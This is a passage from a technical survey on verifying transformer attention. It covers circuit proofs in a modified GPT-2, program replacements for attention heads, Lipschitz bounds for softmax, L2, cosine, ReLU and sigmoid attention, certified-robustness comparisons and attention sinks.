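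Replacing every normalisation step at once ruins the model, so the steps were replaced one at a time. The model was fine-tuned after each replacement, with a penalty that kept the standard deviations similar across tokens. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.080 on OpenWebText, compared with 3.013 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept layer normalisation. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was 0.025. But on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, a tiny share of the sequences raised the average loss of the modified GPT-2 XL to 130, compared with 2.44 for the original.

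Somani applied the method to a GPT-2-scale model with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, using 5,000 training steps and about 1.3 billion tokens. The loss rose by 0.0087, a small fraction of the increase caused by BandNorm. The fixed standard deviations ranged from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output.

### Circuits that fail on fresh prompts

Somani next looked for the part of the model that closes quotation marks and the part that chooses between square and curly brackets. Somani pruned edges while checking the answers on development prompts, then tested the chosen circuit on a separate set of prompts. The circuit had to give the right answer on every prompt in that set, and Somani never reused a test set after seeing the result.

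The circuits kept failing on a few fresh prompts, sometimes on only one. Pruning for the smallest circuit removes contributions until the right answer scores barely above a wrong one on some development prompts, and a slightly different prompt can then put the wrong one ahead. Before the last round, Somani committed to a new selection rule that ranked circuits first by largest worst-case margin and then by number of edges.

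The bracket circuit now passed, but it needed all 144 heads, so the search had not narrowed the behaviour down to particular heads. The quotation-mark circuit still failed on one prompt when Somani stopped the search.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar weakness in vision models. Circuits chosen by sampling stopped agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to the input. They instead give a verifier the network and the circuit side by side, with the same input, and delete a component only if the verifier proves that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. This requires a verifier that can handle the whole network, which was missing at GPT-2 scale.

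### Heads that follow a fixed rule

An earlier circuit shows why a simple program might be enough for quotation marks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, which makes circuits small enough to read in full. In one model, the first feed-forward layer computes two numbers at each token, one that is positive for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, and its query at the last token is constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

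This head's attention depends only on which token is a quotation mark, so it doesn't need a trained query and key. In Somani's program heads, a fixed rule chooses the tokens to attend to. The rule can refer to token identities, positions and fixed distances between positions, and can combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It can't count, so it is less expressive than a C-RASP program. The value and output matrices are still ordinary trained matrices.

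For any given prompt, the rule produces fixed attention weights. In the running example, a rule that selects the first token gives weights of (1, 0, 0) and an output of 4, regardless of the queries and keys. This removes the query-key product and turns the weight-value product into multiplication by a known number. Hard attention would give the same weights here but would still have to compute the scores. A program head also avoids hard attention's training problem, because the rule has no parameters to adjust and the gradient still reaches the values.

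Somani accepted a rule only if it preserved the task answer on every prompt. He used the similarity between the rule's attention pattern and the original head's only as a diagnostic, since different patterns can lead to the same answers.

On the small models from the previous section, these changes greatly reduced the number of assertions, the constraints passed to the solver. With BandNorm and sparsemax, the encoding needed about 113,000 assertions per circuit edge. Removing normalisation reduced this to about 66,000, and program heads reduced it to about 31,000. The first two figures come from quotation-mark circuits with the same five edges, but the third comes from a circuit that Somani extracted again after installing the programs.

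### Keeping the program in use

Replacing an attention head with a program changes the input to later layers, so the model needs some further training. Somani first trained all the parameters and found that the model could stop relying on the program. A correct answer lowers the loss whichever head produces it, and many heads can carry information about a single quotation mark.

Even in the small models, training on the task alone could leave a program with no effect on the answers. When Somani added a training penalty based on deleting individual heads, the mechanism could move to a different head. Deleting the heads both separately and together, while also training the circuit on its own, eventually worked. This sometimes took several rounds because extracting the circuit again revealed a new path. At GPT-2 scale, retraining the whole model failed.

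The method that worked at this scale was constrained calibration, in which Somani froze every parameter except the value and output matrices of the program heads. For two heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small, these matrices contain about 197,000 of the model's roughly 124 million parameters.

Let *M* be the model before the intervention and *M̃* the finished model. Write *L* for the operation that sets the output of the program heads to zero. Everything outside those heads is identical in the two models, so for every input *x*

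$$L(\tilde{M})(x) = L(M)(x)$$

This follows from the construction and needs no experiment. Calibration cannot have created a new route around the program, because any such route would still work with the program heads switched off, and the two sides of the equation would then differ. The equation does not rule out routes that existed before calibration.

### The verified circuit

The finished quotation-mark circuit has three edges. Like the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, it has an early feed-forward layer followed by attention in a later layer. Somani verified the finished circuit on all 1,280 development and test prompts from the last round of the search. It has the same four properties that Somani proved for the small models.

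Once layer normalisation is gone, robustness to changes in the last internal vector reduces to a short calculation. The lead of the right quotation mark over the wrong one is now a linear function of the last internal vector, with one coefficient *w*ᵢ for each entry. If every entry can change by up to ε, the lead can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a prompt with lead *m*, the largest safe change is therefore

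$$\rho = \frac{m}{|w_1| + \dots + |w_{768}|}$$

For example, if there were three entries with coefficients of 2, −1 and 0.5, a lead of 0.7 would give a radius of 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. This radius is exact because a larger change in the worst direction reverses the answer. The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts is 0.01515, about 5% of the fixed standard deviation near the model's output, so the guarantee covers only small changes.

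The whole verification took 66.61 seconds. Multiplying out the matrices once in exact fractions took about 16 seconds, and the individual prompts took the rest, at about 0.04 seconds each. For a given prompt, the program's choice and the sign of every number entering a LeakyReLU are known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver doesn't need to search. As a check, Somani also gave the solver the full encoding for eight prompts, with every intermediate variable kept, and the results agreed.

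The finished model's perplexity is 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the program was installed, an increase of 3.6%.

### What the proof leaves open

Somani states that the result does not verify unmodified GPT-2. The model uses sparsemax and has no layer normalisation, and two of its heads follow rules that a search selected for this task. The proof covers a three-edge circuit inside that model. Somani presents the work as a way to construct a model with a provable mechanism, and the result supports that claim, but it does not show how GPT-2 itself closes quotation marks.

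Redundancy is a more serious limitation. With both heads switched off, the base model still answered all but 24 of the 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%). Since calibration changes nothing outside the heads, the finished model has the same way of answering without them. The proof that every edge is necessary therefore applies only to the circuit with everything else deleted, and it doesn't show that the full model depends on those edges.

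Requiring each edge to be necessary on its own is a weak condition, because several edges may still be removable together. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that compute *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so the output is *x*₂. Deleting any one component breaks the circuit, but deleting both copies of *x*₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works. A three-edge circuit is easy to check for this, since only four smaller combinations of edges remain to be tested after the single deletions.

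Somani responds to the redundancy concern that the method rules out new bypasses and openly measures the existing one. For behaviours spread across many components, Somani suggests future work on a form of fine-tuning that would move the behaviour into a program and still allow an exact comparison with the program switched off.

As with the small models, running the circuit on every listed prompt would settle all the properties except robustness. Somani replies that a solver can express several kinds of claim in one language and return a counterexample when a claim fails. But at GPT-2 scale, even the robustness check reduced to a formula. The construction of the circuit made the proof possible, and the solver contributed almost nothing.

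The guarantee is also limited to the prompts on the list. Somani makes no claim about unseen prompts, since the list includes all the prompts that had served as tests.

### Python programs for many heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced far more heads, but their programs match the heads only approximately. They recorded the attention weights of BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on simple children's stories. For each head, they gave a language model a summary of that head's weights and asked it to write a Python function that predicts them from the text. They produced one program for each of the 1,664 heads, for about $150 in total.

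A program's score is the overlap between its predicted attention weights and the real ones. This is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. In the running example, the softmax weights are (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). A program that predicts (1, 0, 0) has an overlap of 0.51/1.50, or about 34%. One that predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores about 68%.

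With the best program in the library for each head, the average overlap was 79% for Llama-3B. For GPT-2, the paper gives 69% in one place and 61% in another. The best program was usually one written for a different head (95.8% of the time in GPT-2). Many heads mostly attend to the first token, so a few generic programs fit a large number of them.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads the programs imitated best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, measured on the same kind of stories the programs were written from. Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks held up until 30% to 40% of the heads had been replaced.

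A small loss in performance when a program replaces a head is weak evidence that the program explains the head, because many heads have little measurable effect on these tests. When Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead, perplexity rose more than it did with programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, replacement and deletion were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected. On the question-answering benchmarks, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 until about half the heads were affected. The programs' advantage over deletion comes from the heads replaced later, which the programs imitate less well.

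Hayes and colleagues begin with the heads that are easiest to imitate, whereas Somani has to replace the heads that take part in one particular task. This helps to explain why replacing Somani's two heads raises perplexity by as much as 3.6%, although the texts and models differ too.

Hayes and colleagues describe programs as formally verifiable but do not verify any. Verifying them could be difficult because they may call spaCy, a language-processing library that normally relies on trained models. A proof about a program also would not apply to the head it replaces, because the two overlap only partially.

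Even perfect agreement on a dataset does not prove that a program is equivalent to a circuit. In another of Somani's experiments, a short program for tracking quotation marks matched a circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver then found a three-token input on which they differed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program chose a double mark and the circuit chose a single one. No program in the family Somani searched was equivalent to the circuit on every input in the test domain. For a bracket-counting task, the solver did prove that a program and a circuit were equivalent on every listed input.

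### Making values readable

Both kinds of program replace the rule for where a head attends. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, leaves the queries, keys and softmax alone and changes what the head passes on. The simplest version applies a sigmoid to each entry of the value:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

where *u* is the ordinary value entry. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Oskin reads it as the degree to which some feature is present at a token. A more elaborate version computes two such numbers, *A* and *B*, and passes on *A* × *B*, meaning "both present", and *A* × (1 − *B*), meaning "*A* without *B*".

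Oskin adds two penalties during training because the sigmoid alone does not make entries readable. One pushes entries towards 0, so that each responds to few tokens. The other is *v*(1 − *v*), which is largest at 0.5 and pushes entries towards 0 or 1. Oskin counts an entry as selective if it varies between tokens and lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of them. In models with 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of value entries were selective in 14 of the 15 settings tested. Some had recognisable meanings, such as people or the economy, but only about half of a sample were easy to interpret.

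The penalty *v*(1 − *v*) has a flaw, which Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, explains with an identity. If an entry has mean μ over the tokens, its average penalty is

$$\mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance}$$

An entry that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the others has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. An entry that is always 0 also has a penalty of zero, although it carries no information. Training often produces entries that are always 0, and adding a minimum variance for each entry prevents this. In the resulting model, 50% of the attention value entries were selective, as were 78% of the corresponding numbers in the feed-forward layers.

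The evidence for Oskin's claim that these models equal a conventional one in quality is limited to one training run per design. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with conventional heads scored 25.4%. Models with a sigmoid on every value scored 21.4% with the first penalty alone and 23.1% with both. Models that also had readable feed-forward layers came closer, and some scored slightly above the conventional model after one pass through the training data. After a second pass, two of them reached 26.4% and 26.2%, against 27.5% for the conventional model, and their perplexity on the test was 21% to 26% higher. A small loss of capability therefore seems more likely than none.

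The design gives a verifier a simple bound, since every entry of the head's output before the output matrix lies between 0 and 1 for every possible input. Each entry is a weighted average of numbers in that range, and the softmax weights are never negative and sum to one. But the design keeps the query-key product and softmax, and the sigmoid adds another exponential. Oskin measures how readable the entries are but does not prove anything about the model's answers.

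Readable features can also be unstable. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features of a sparse stand-in for GPT-2's layer 6 stayed stable when words were replaced with synonyms. Even after training designed to make verification easier, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. They attribute much of this instability to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word with a synonym. Labels on Oskin's value entries would need a similar test before an auditor could rely on them.

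| Work | What changes in attention | Measured cost | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani | Rules choose where two heads attend | Perplexity up 3.6%, after a 0.0087 rise in loss from removing normalisation | Four properties of a three-edge circuit on 1,280 prompts |
| Hayes and colleagues | Python programs choose where a quarter of the heads attend | Perplexity up 16% on average | Nothing |
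| Oskin | Every value entry lies between 0 and 1 | LAMBADA accuracy about one point lower after two passes | Nothing about the model's answers |

Somani's method may not need sparsemax. The proof never encodes the frozen part of the model, so the remaining heads could in principle use ordinary softmax, and the same calibration could start from an existing pretrained model. Somani calls this an important next test. If it works, a proof about one narrow mechanism would require replacing only the heads in that mechanism.

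## Distance-based attention and limits on sensitivity

Somani's proofs hold only for a list of prompts. A Lipschitz constant covers every input, because it limits how much the outputs can change when the input changes by a given amount. Dot-product attention has no such constant, so researchers have changed how a head compares queries with keys. The main alternatives keep softmax.

### From a constant to a certified radius

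As the opening section explained, a classifier's answer cannot change if the input moves by less than *m*/(√2 *L*), where *L* bounds the Lipschitz constant and *m* is the gap between the top two outputs. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the highest output by *m*/2 and raises the second-highest by *m*/2, which moves the outputs by *m*/√2 in total.

Certificates for colour images often use a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and distance measured over the whole image. To certify that radius, a model needs a gap of 0.2 if its constant is 1 and a gap of 2 if its constant is 10. Dividing all the outputs by 10 would shrink the constant and the gap equally, so the radius would stay the same. Training therefore has to aim for a large gap relative to the constant. Brau and colleagues describe one method that penalises the model whenever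 the gap is smaller than the target radius requires.

The usual way to obtain a known constant is to build the whole network from layers whose constants are at most 1. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and ReLU both have a constant of exactly 1, so they meet this requirement, but dot-product attention does not.

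### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the sensitivity of dot-product attention has no upper limit. An example with three tokens shows why. The tokens are the numbers 0, *t* and −*t*, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's query is 0, so its three scores are 0, each weight is 1/3, and the output is 0.

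If the first token moves slightly above 0, the score of *t* rises and the score of −*t* falls. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

$$\frac{2t^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}$$

This is 1 for *t* = 1, 67 for *t* = 10 and 6,667 for *t* = 100. With *t* = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to about 5.8. One factor of *t* comes from the keys, which multiply any change in the query, and the other comes from the values.

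*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) attributes this result to softmax, while Brau and colleagues attribute it to the bilinear query-key product. Softmax cannot cause unlimited growth by itself, because its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Replacing softmax with sparsemax makes the example worse, because the derivative becomes 2*t*² + 1/3.

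### Limits for tokens of bounded size

Inside a real transformer, layer normalisation keeps the token vectors within a fixed size before they reach a head. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a Lipschitz bound for this case. If no token vector is longer than *R*, and each of *n* tokens attends only to itself and earlier ones, the constant of a head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}$$

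Here ‖*V*‖ and ‖*A*‖ are the largest singular values of the value matrix and of the combined query and key matrices, with the division by √*d* included in *A*. For an encoder, *n* + 1 becomes 4*n* + 1. If both singular values are 1, the bound for 100 tokens of length up to 10 is about 1,740. Quadrupling the number of tokens doubles the bound to about 3,470, and doubling their maximum length instead quadruples it to about 6,960.

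Sensitivity can grow with √*n* because many tokens can attend to the same one. If every token gives all its attention to one token, and that token's value moves by some distance, all *n* outputs move by the same distance and the combined change is √*n* times as long. Hard attention with this pattern would be just as sensitive. Castin and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of softmax attention does grow at this rate for some inputs at the lengths used in practice. They also give a bound that does not depend on length, but it grows exponentially with *R*² and is about 2 × 10⁸⁹ for the tokens of length 10 above.

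Ordinary text is less extreme. Castin and colleagues measured the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT and an untrained GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens. Sensitivity grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so it about doubled when a passage was 16 times as long. In a trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √*n*, apparently because the sizes of the token vectors also varied with text length.

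*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a head's sensitivity at a particular input also depends on how it distributes its attention. With two tokens, softmax multiplies a small change in the scores by at most 0.5 when the weights are equal, but by at most about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Yudin and colleagues turn their bound into a training penalty that makes attention less sensitive. But low sensitivity at one input does not certify the head over the whole radius, because the weights can be more equal at other inputs within it.

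Layer normalisation can keep tokens small, but it divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, so its own sensitivity grows without limit as those entries become nearly equal. Practical versions add a small number to the variance, often 0.00001, which limits the magnification to about 316 before rescaling. Multiplying such factors over many layers gives a bound too large to be useful for certification.

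### Scoring by distance

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a key by its squared Euclidean distance from the query:

$$s_j = -\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax then turns the scores into weights. With the tokens 0, *t* and −*t*, the first token's scores are 0, −*t*² and −*t*². At *t* = 10, the two distant tokens receive almost no weight, and the derivative falls from 67 to about 1. It never exceeds about 1.65, whatever the value of *t*.

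Expanding the square gives a score of 2*q*·*k*ⱼ minus the squared lengths of the query and the key, all divided by √*d*. The query's squared length is the same for every key, so it cancels in softmax, leaving a dot-product score with a penalty for long keys.

L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant even though it contains the bilinear product, which Brau and colleagues write that Lipschitz attention must avoid. The constant is finite because softmax's exponential reduces a distant token's weight faster than the distance grows, so softmax helps to provide the guarantee. L2 attention should be no easier than standard attention for bound propagation, since both products remain.

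The query and key matrices must be identical for the sensitivity to have a limit. Each token's key then equals its query, so its distance from itself is zero and its score with itself is always the highest possible. With different matrices, a token's own key can be far from its query, and two distant tokens can share nearly all the weight, which makes the sensitivity unlimited again.

Unlike Castin and colleagues' bound, the bound for L2 attention does not depend on the size of the tokens, but it does depend on their number. Leaving aside factors for the weight matrices and the key length, it is

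$$\sqrt{n}\,(4c+1), \quad \text{where } c\,e^{c+1} = n-1$$

This bound is about 115 for 100 tokens and about 2,640 for 10,000. If we measure changes by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length, the √*n* factor disappears and the bound grows only logarithmically, from about 11.5 to 26.4.

L2 attention loses little capability compared with dot-product attention. Kim and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention (8 layers) and 1.008 for L2 attention (12 layers). With two layers, L2 attention was clearly worse, at 1.168 compared with 1.061. However, dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers. Dividing each L2 attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, so that it could not magnify changes in its input, gave a best loss of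 1.029 and required 16 layers.

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) replaced the attention in 14 pretrained image transformers, the largest of which had 304 million parameters. After retraining, accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points lower. But the bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants were at least 2 × 10²⁷. Although a finite constant is easy to obtain, making it small requires further restrictions on the weights.

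### Scoring by angle

*LipsFormer* (2023) presents an image transformer that uses scaled cosine attention. This attention divides the query and key by their lengths before taking the dot product, then multiplies the result by a scale. The score depends only on the angle between the two vectors and cannot exceed the scale. In the running example, a scale of 1 gives the same scores as before, 1, 0.5 and 0. Making the first key ten times as long would raise its dot-product score to 10 but leave its cosine score at 1.

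Limiting the scores in this way does not remove the growth with √*n* at ordinary text lengths. With a scale of 5, one token can receive *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as another. A single token can therefore take at least half of every token's attention in texts of up to about 22,000 tokens, and changing it can shift all the outputs together. Its influence shrinks in much longer texts.

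The division also makes the cosine unstable near zero, where a tiny change can reverse a vector's direction and move the cosine from 1 to −1. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this. But *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) notes that the official LipsFormer code may set this constant to zero, which could make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

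LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with a step that centres the entries without dividing by their standard deviation, and it limits the weight given to each layer's contribution. These changes are meant to stabilise training, not to support certification, and nothing keeps the weight matrices small during training. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer language model, its Lipschitz bound reached 10¹³⁰.

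### The cost of enforcing a small constant

Newhouse and colleagues keep dot-product scores and softmax but remove layer normalisation, cap the size of the token embeddings, and restrict the largest singular value of the other weight matrices after every training step. These limits bound the size of every layer's input, and therefore the sensitivity of its attention.

They also divide the dot product by *d* instead of √*d*. If a query and a key each have 64 entries, all equal to 1, their dot product is 64, so the standard score is 8 and the new score is 1. If typical entries are no larger than 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1. Attention then has a constant of at most 1 by an earlier theorem, not counting the factor for computing the queries, keys and values.

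Adding each layer's result to its input could still double the constant at every step, reaching 4,096 after 12 steps. Newhouse and colleagues therefore take a weighted average. With 12 layers, the new vector is 11/12 of the old one plus 1/12 of the layer's result. This prevents the constant from growing only if the vectors stay small, and the researchers had to relax that condition to get good performance.

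They trained models with 145 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and measured how often the most likely next token was correct:

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The constrained model needed four times as much text to match the standard model, and its sensitivity bound was 10²⁶⁴. That bound is too large to give a useful certificate, since even a gap of 10 between the top two outputs would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶². The bound is probably very loose, though, because the constrained model's largest activation across 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model.

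A much smaller model with a constant below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly in Shakespeare's works. Its loss was 1.29, lower than a published baseline's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. Predicting characters in a small collection is easier than predicting tokens of web text, so this result doesn't show that a small constant is harmless in general.

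The narrow range of scores may explain part of the loss of accuracy on web text. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight is at most *e*², or about 7.4, times the smallest. The best match among 1,000 tokens then gets at most about 0.7% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by a larger constant allows sharper attention but also raises the Lipschitz bound.

Even the constant of 10 gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square, the typical size of an entry, instead of their Euclidean length. The output has about 50,000 entries, and a change with a root mean square of 0.01 could be concentrated in two of them, closing a gap between them of 0.01 × √50,000 × √2, or about 3.2. A gap of 3 is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if every token's vector changes by less than about 0.1% of its maximum size.

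### Certified transformers and their rivals

In their review, Brau and colleagues conclude that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

Gupta and Verma's results show that this conclusion is too strong as worded. They start from a trained image transformer, replace its attention with L2 attention, and repeatedly shrink the weights while keeping each layer's outputs close to the originals. They then certify the modified transformer at the same radii as convolutional networks treated with the same method. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides a more recent comparison with a network that uses neither attention nor convolution. For each network, the percentage below is the share of all test images that were both classified correctly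 and certified.

| Images | Radius | L2 transformer, Gupta and Verma | Convolutional network, Gupta and Verma | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 54.5% | 61.3% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 33.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 9.1% | 25.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 2.3% | 26.3% | 35.0% |

The transformer comes close only on MNIST's handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, part of the gap exists because the transformer really is fragile. A search for harmful changes reduced its accuracy from 75.1% to 42.7%, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than 42.7%.

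For large transformers, loose bounds seem to be the bigger problem. On ImageNet, Gupta and Verma certified 21.7% of images for their smallest model and 17.3% for another of similar size, but none for the other 12. The attack reduced the accuracy of the largest model of the standard design only from 77.8% to 74.8%, yet that model's Lipschitz bound was 1.7 billion. One of the smaller models had a bound of 73, but even that requires a gap of about 14.6 between the top two outputs to certify an image at the radius of 36/255.

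The certificates may also be unsound. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound the fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, but their explanation omits layer normalisation, which standard image transformers contain. If their certified models include it, the stated constants are incomplete.

Other evidence supports the more cautious version of Brau and colleagues' conclusion, that transformers are certified less often at the same radius. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports that Lipschitz transformers did not outperform a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and attributes this to loose bounds for attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a design for certified transformers whose attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But results about which functions such models can approximate do not show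 that the models can be certified at large radii.

The strongest of these image certificates come from models without attention. LipNeXt multiplies each position's vector by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the entries to neighbouring positions, and multiplies by the inverse matrix. These steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, so their Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. With two billion parameters, LipNeXt certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 and classified 57.0% correctly. The best convolutional network in the comparison certified 40.7%. *LipShiFT* (2025) also replaces attention with shifts, because the Lipschitz constant of L2 attention depends on input size and is difficult to bound tightly.

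A shift always moves information between fixed relative positions, whereas attention can find a token by its content. Processing images seems to require this ability less than processing text does, and Hu and colleagues did not test language. Their results therefore do not show that a language model could use shifts instead of attention.

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee without changing attention. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Brau and colleagues explain that the method works with any classifier, including a softmax transformer, and certifies a larger radius when the vote is more decisive. But it requires many runs per input, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and it applies to the majority vote instead of the original model's answer.

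## ReLU and sigmoid attention

L2 attention changes the scores but keeps softmax, whereas ReLU and sigmoid attention keep the dot-product scores and replace softmax with a function applied to each score separately. The resulting weights no longer have to sum to one.

ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and usually divides by the number of tokens *n*:

$$a_j = \frac{\max(0,\, s_j)}{n}$$

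In the running example, the scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give weights of about (0.33, 0.17, 0) and an output of 1.67, compared with 2.64 for softmax. Sigmoid attention uses

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j+b)}}$$

where *b* is a constant bias. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, recommend setting *b* to −ln *n*. The weights are then about (0.48, 0.35, 0.25), which sum to 1.08, and the output is 2.61.

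Both formulas depend on the input length because the total weight would otherwise grow with it. Without the bias, a score of 0 gives a sigmoid weight of 0.5, so 4,096 tokens with scores near 0 would have a total weight of about 2,048. Softmax prevents this because its weights always sum to 1 for each token. In *Rethinking Attention*, Saratchandran, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show that with softmax, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights in a head is at most √*n* for *n* tokens. They argue that this limit makes softmax work well, and that the weights do not need to be probabilities. Their evidence comes from polynomial weights, which the next section covers.

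### What changes for a verifier

Without the shared denominator, each weight depends on only one score. Suppose again that each score can move by up to 0.1. The largest possible ReLU output is 4 × 1.1/3 + 2 × 0.6/3, or about 1.87, and interval arithmetic gives exactly this bound because the first two weights can reach their maximums together. With softmax, the same method gave a bound of 2.93, above the true maximum of 2.78.

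Two of the methods described earlier also become simpler. Vertex-Softmax has to sort the tokens to find the worst corner of the box, but with separate weights, the verifier can choose each score using only the sign of that token's coefficient. Ataei's exact method for a fixed query has to search for a threshold λ because of the denominator, and the verifier can skip this search when there is no denominator.

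ReLU attention also suits complete solvers. For ten scores, it needs ten yes-or-no variables, whereas the sparsemax encoding of Liao and colleagues needs 100 just to sort them. ReLU attention is made of polynomial pieces, so Tarski's result guarantees that a complete algorithm exists. Sigmoid attention has no such guarantee because it keeps an exponential for every score.

Both products remain, however. Ataei's hardness proof needs an output that increases with the score. Sigmoid attention's output always does, and ReLU attention's does when the score is positive, which should be enough because the largest score in the construction is positive. Finding the worst case should therefore still be NP-hard when the query and a key vary together.

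The sensitivity of these heads is also unbounded. For the tokens 0, *t* and −*t* from the previous section, the derivative of the first output is 0.375*t*² + 0.25 with sigmoid attention and *t*²/3 with ReLU attention. At *t* = 10, these are about 38 and 33, compared with 67 for softmax. This supports the view of Brau and colleagues that the bilinear product is the obstacle.

Ramapuram and colleagues describe sigmoid attention as far less sensitive than softmax in the worst case. Their bound on a head's sensitivity is

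$$\|V\|\left(w + 2w'\|A\|\,r^2\right)$$

where *w* is *n* times the largest possible weight, *w*′ is *n* times the steepest slope of the sigmoid, and *r*² is the average squared length of the tokens. They compare its growth with *r*² to an exponential worst case for softmax. But that exponential result allows texts of any length, and at a fixed length the softmax bound of Castin and colleagues also grows with the square of the token size. For an encoder with 100 tokens of length up to 10 and singular values of 1, the sigmoid bound is 5,100 and the softmax bound about 3,470. The measurements favour sigmoid more clearly. Both kinds of head were much less sensitive than the bounds allow, and with the recommended bias, sigmoid heads were less sensitive than softmax heads.

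Softmax keeps a head's output within the range of the values, and dropping it also removes this useful limit. With ReLU attention, doubling every token vector makes the scores four times as large and the output eight times as large. With sigmoid attention, each weight stays below 1, but the weights can add up to almost *n*.

Nobody appears to have formally certified a trained transformer with ReLU or sigmoid attention. The earlier verifiers that Ataei lists cover softmax and sparsemax. Liu and colleagues use ReLU only inside the verifier. The claim that these designs would be easier to verify is therefore an expectation based on the form of the functions.

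### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, whose value contributes almost nothing to the output. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

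*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives two examples of attention sinks from earlier studies. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. Sinks are also associated with very large activations, which make models harder to compress, and removing the sink token from memory during long generation can ruin the output.

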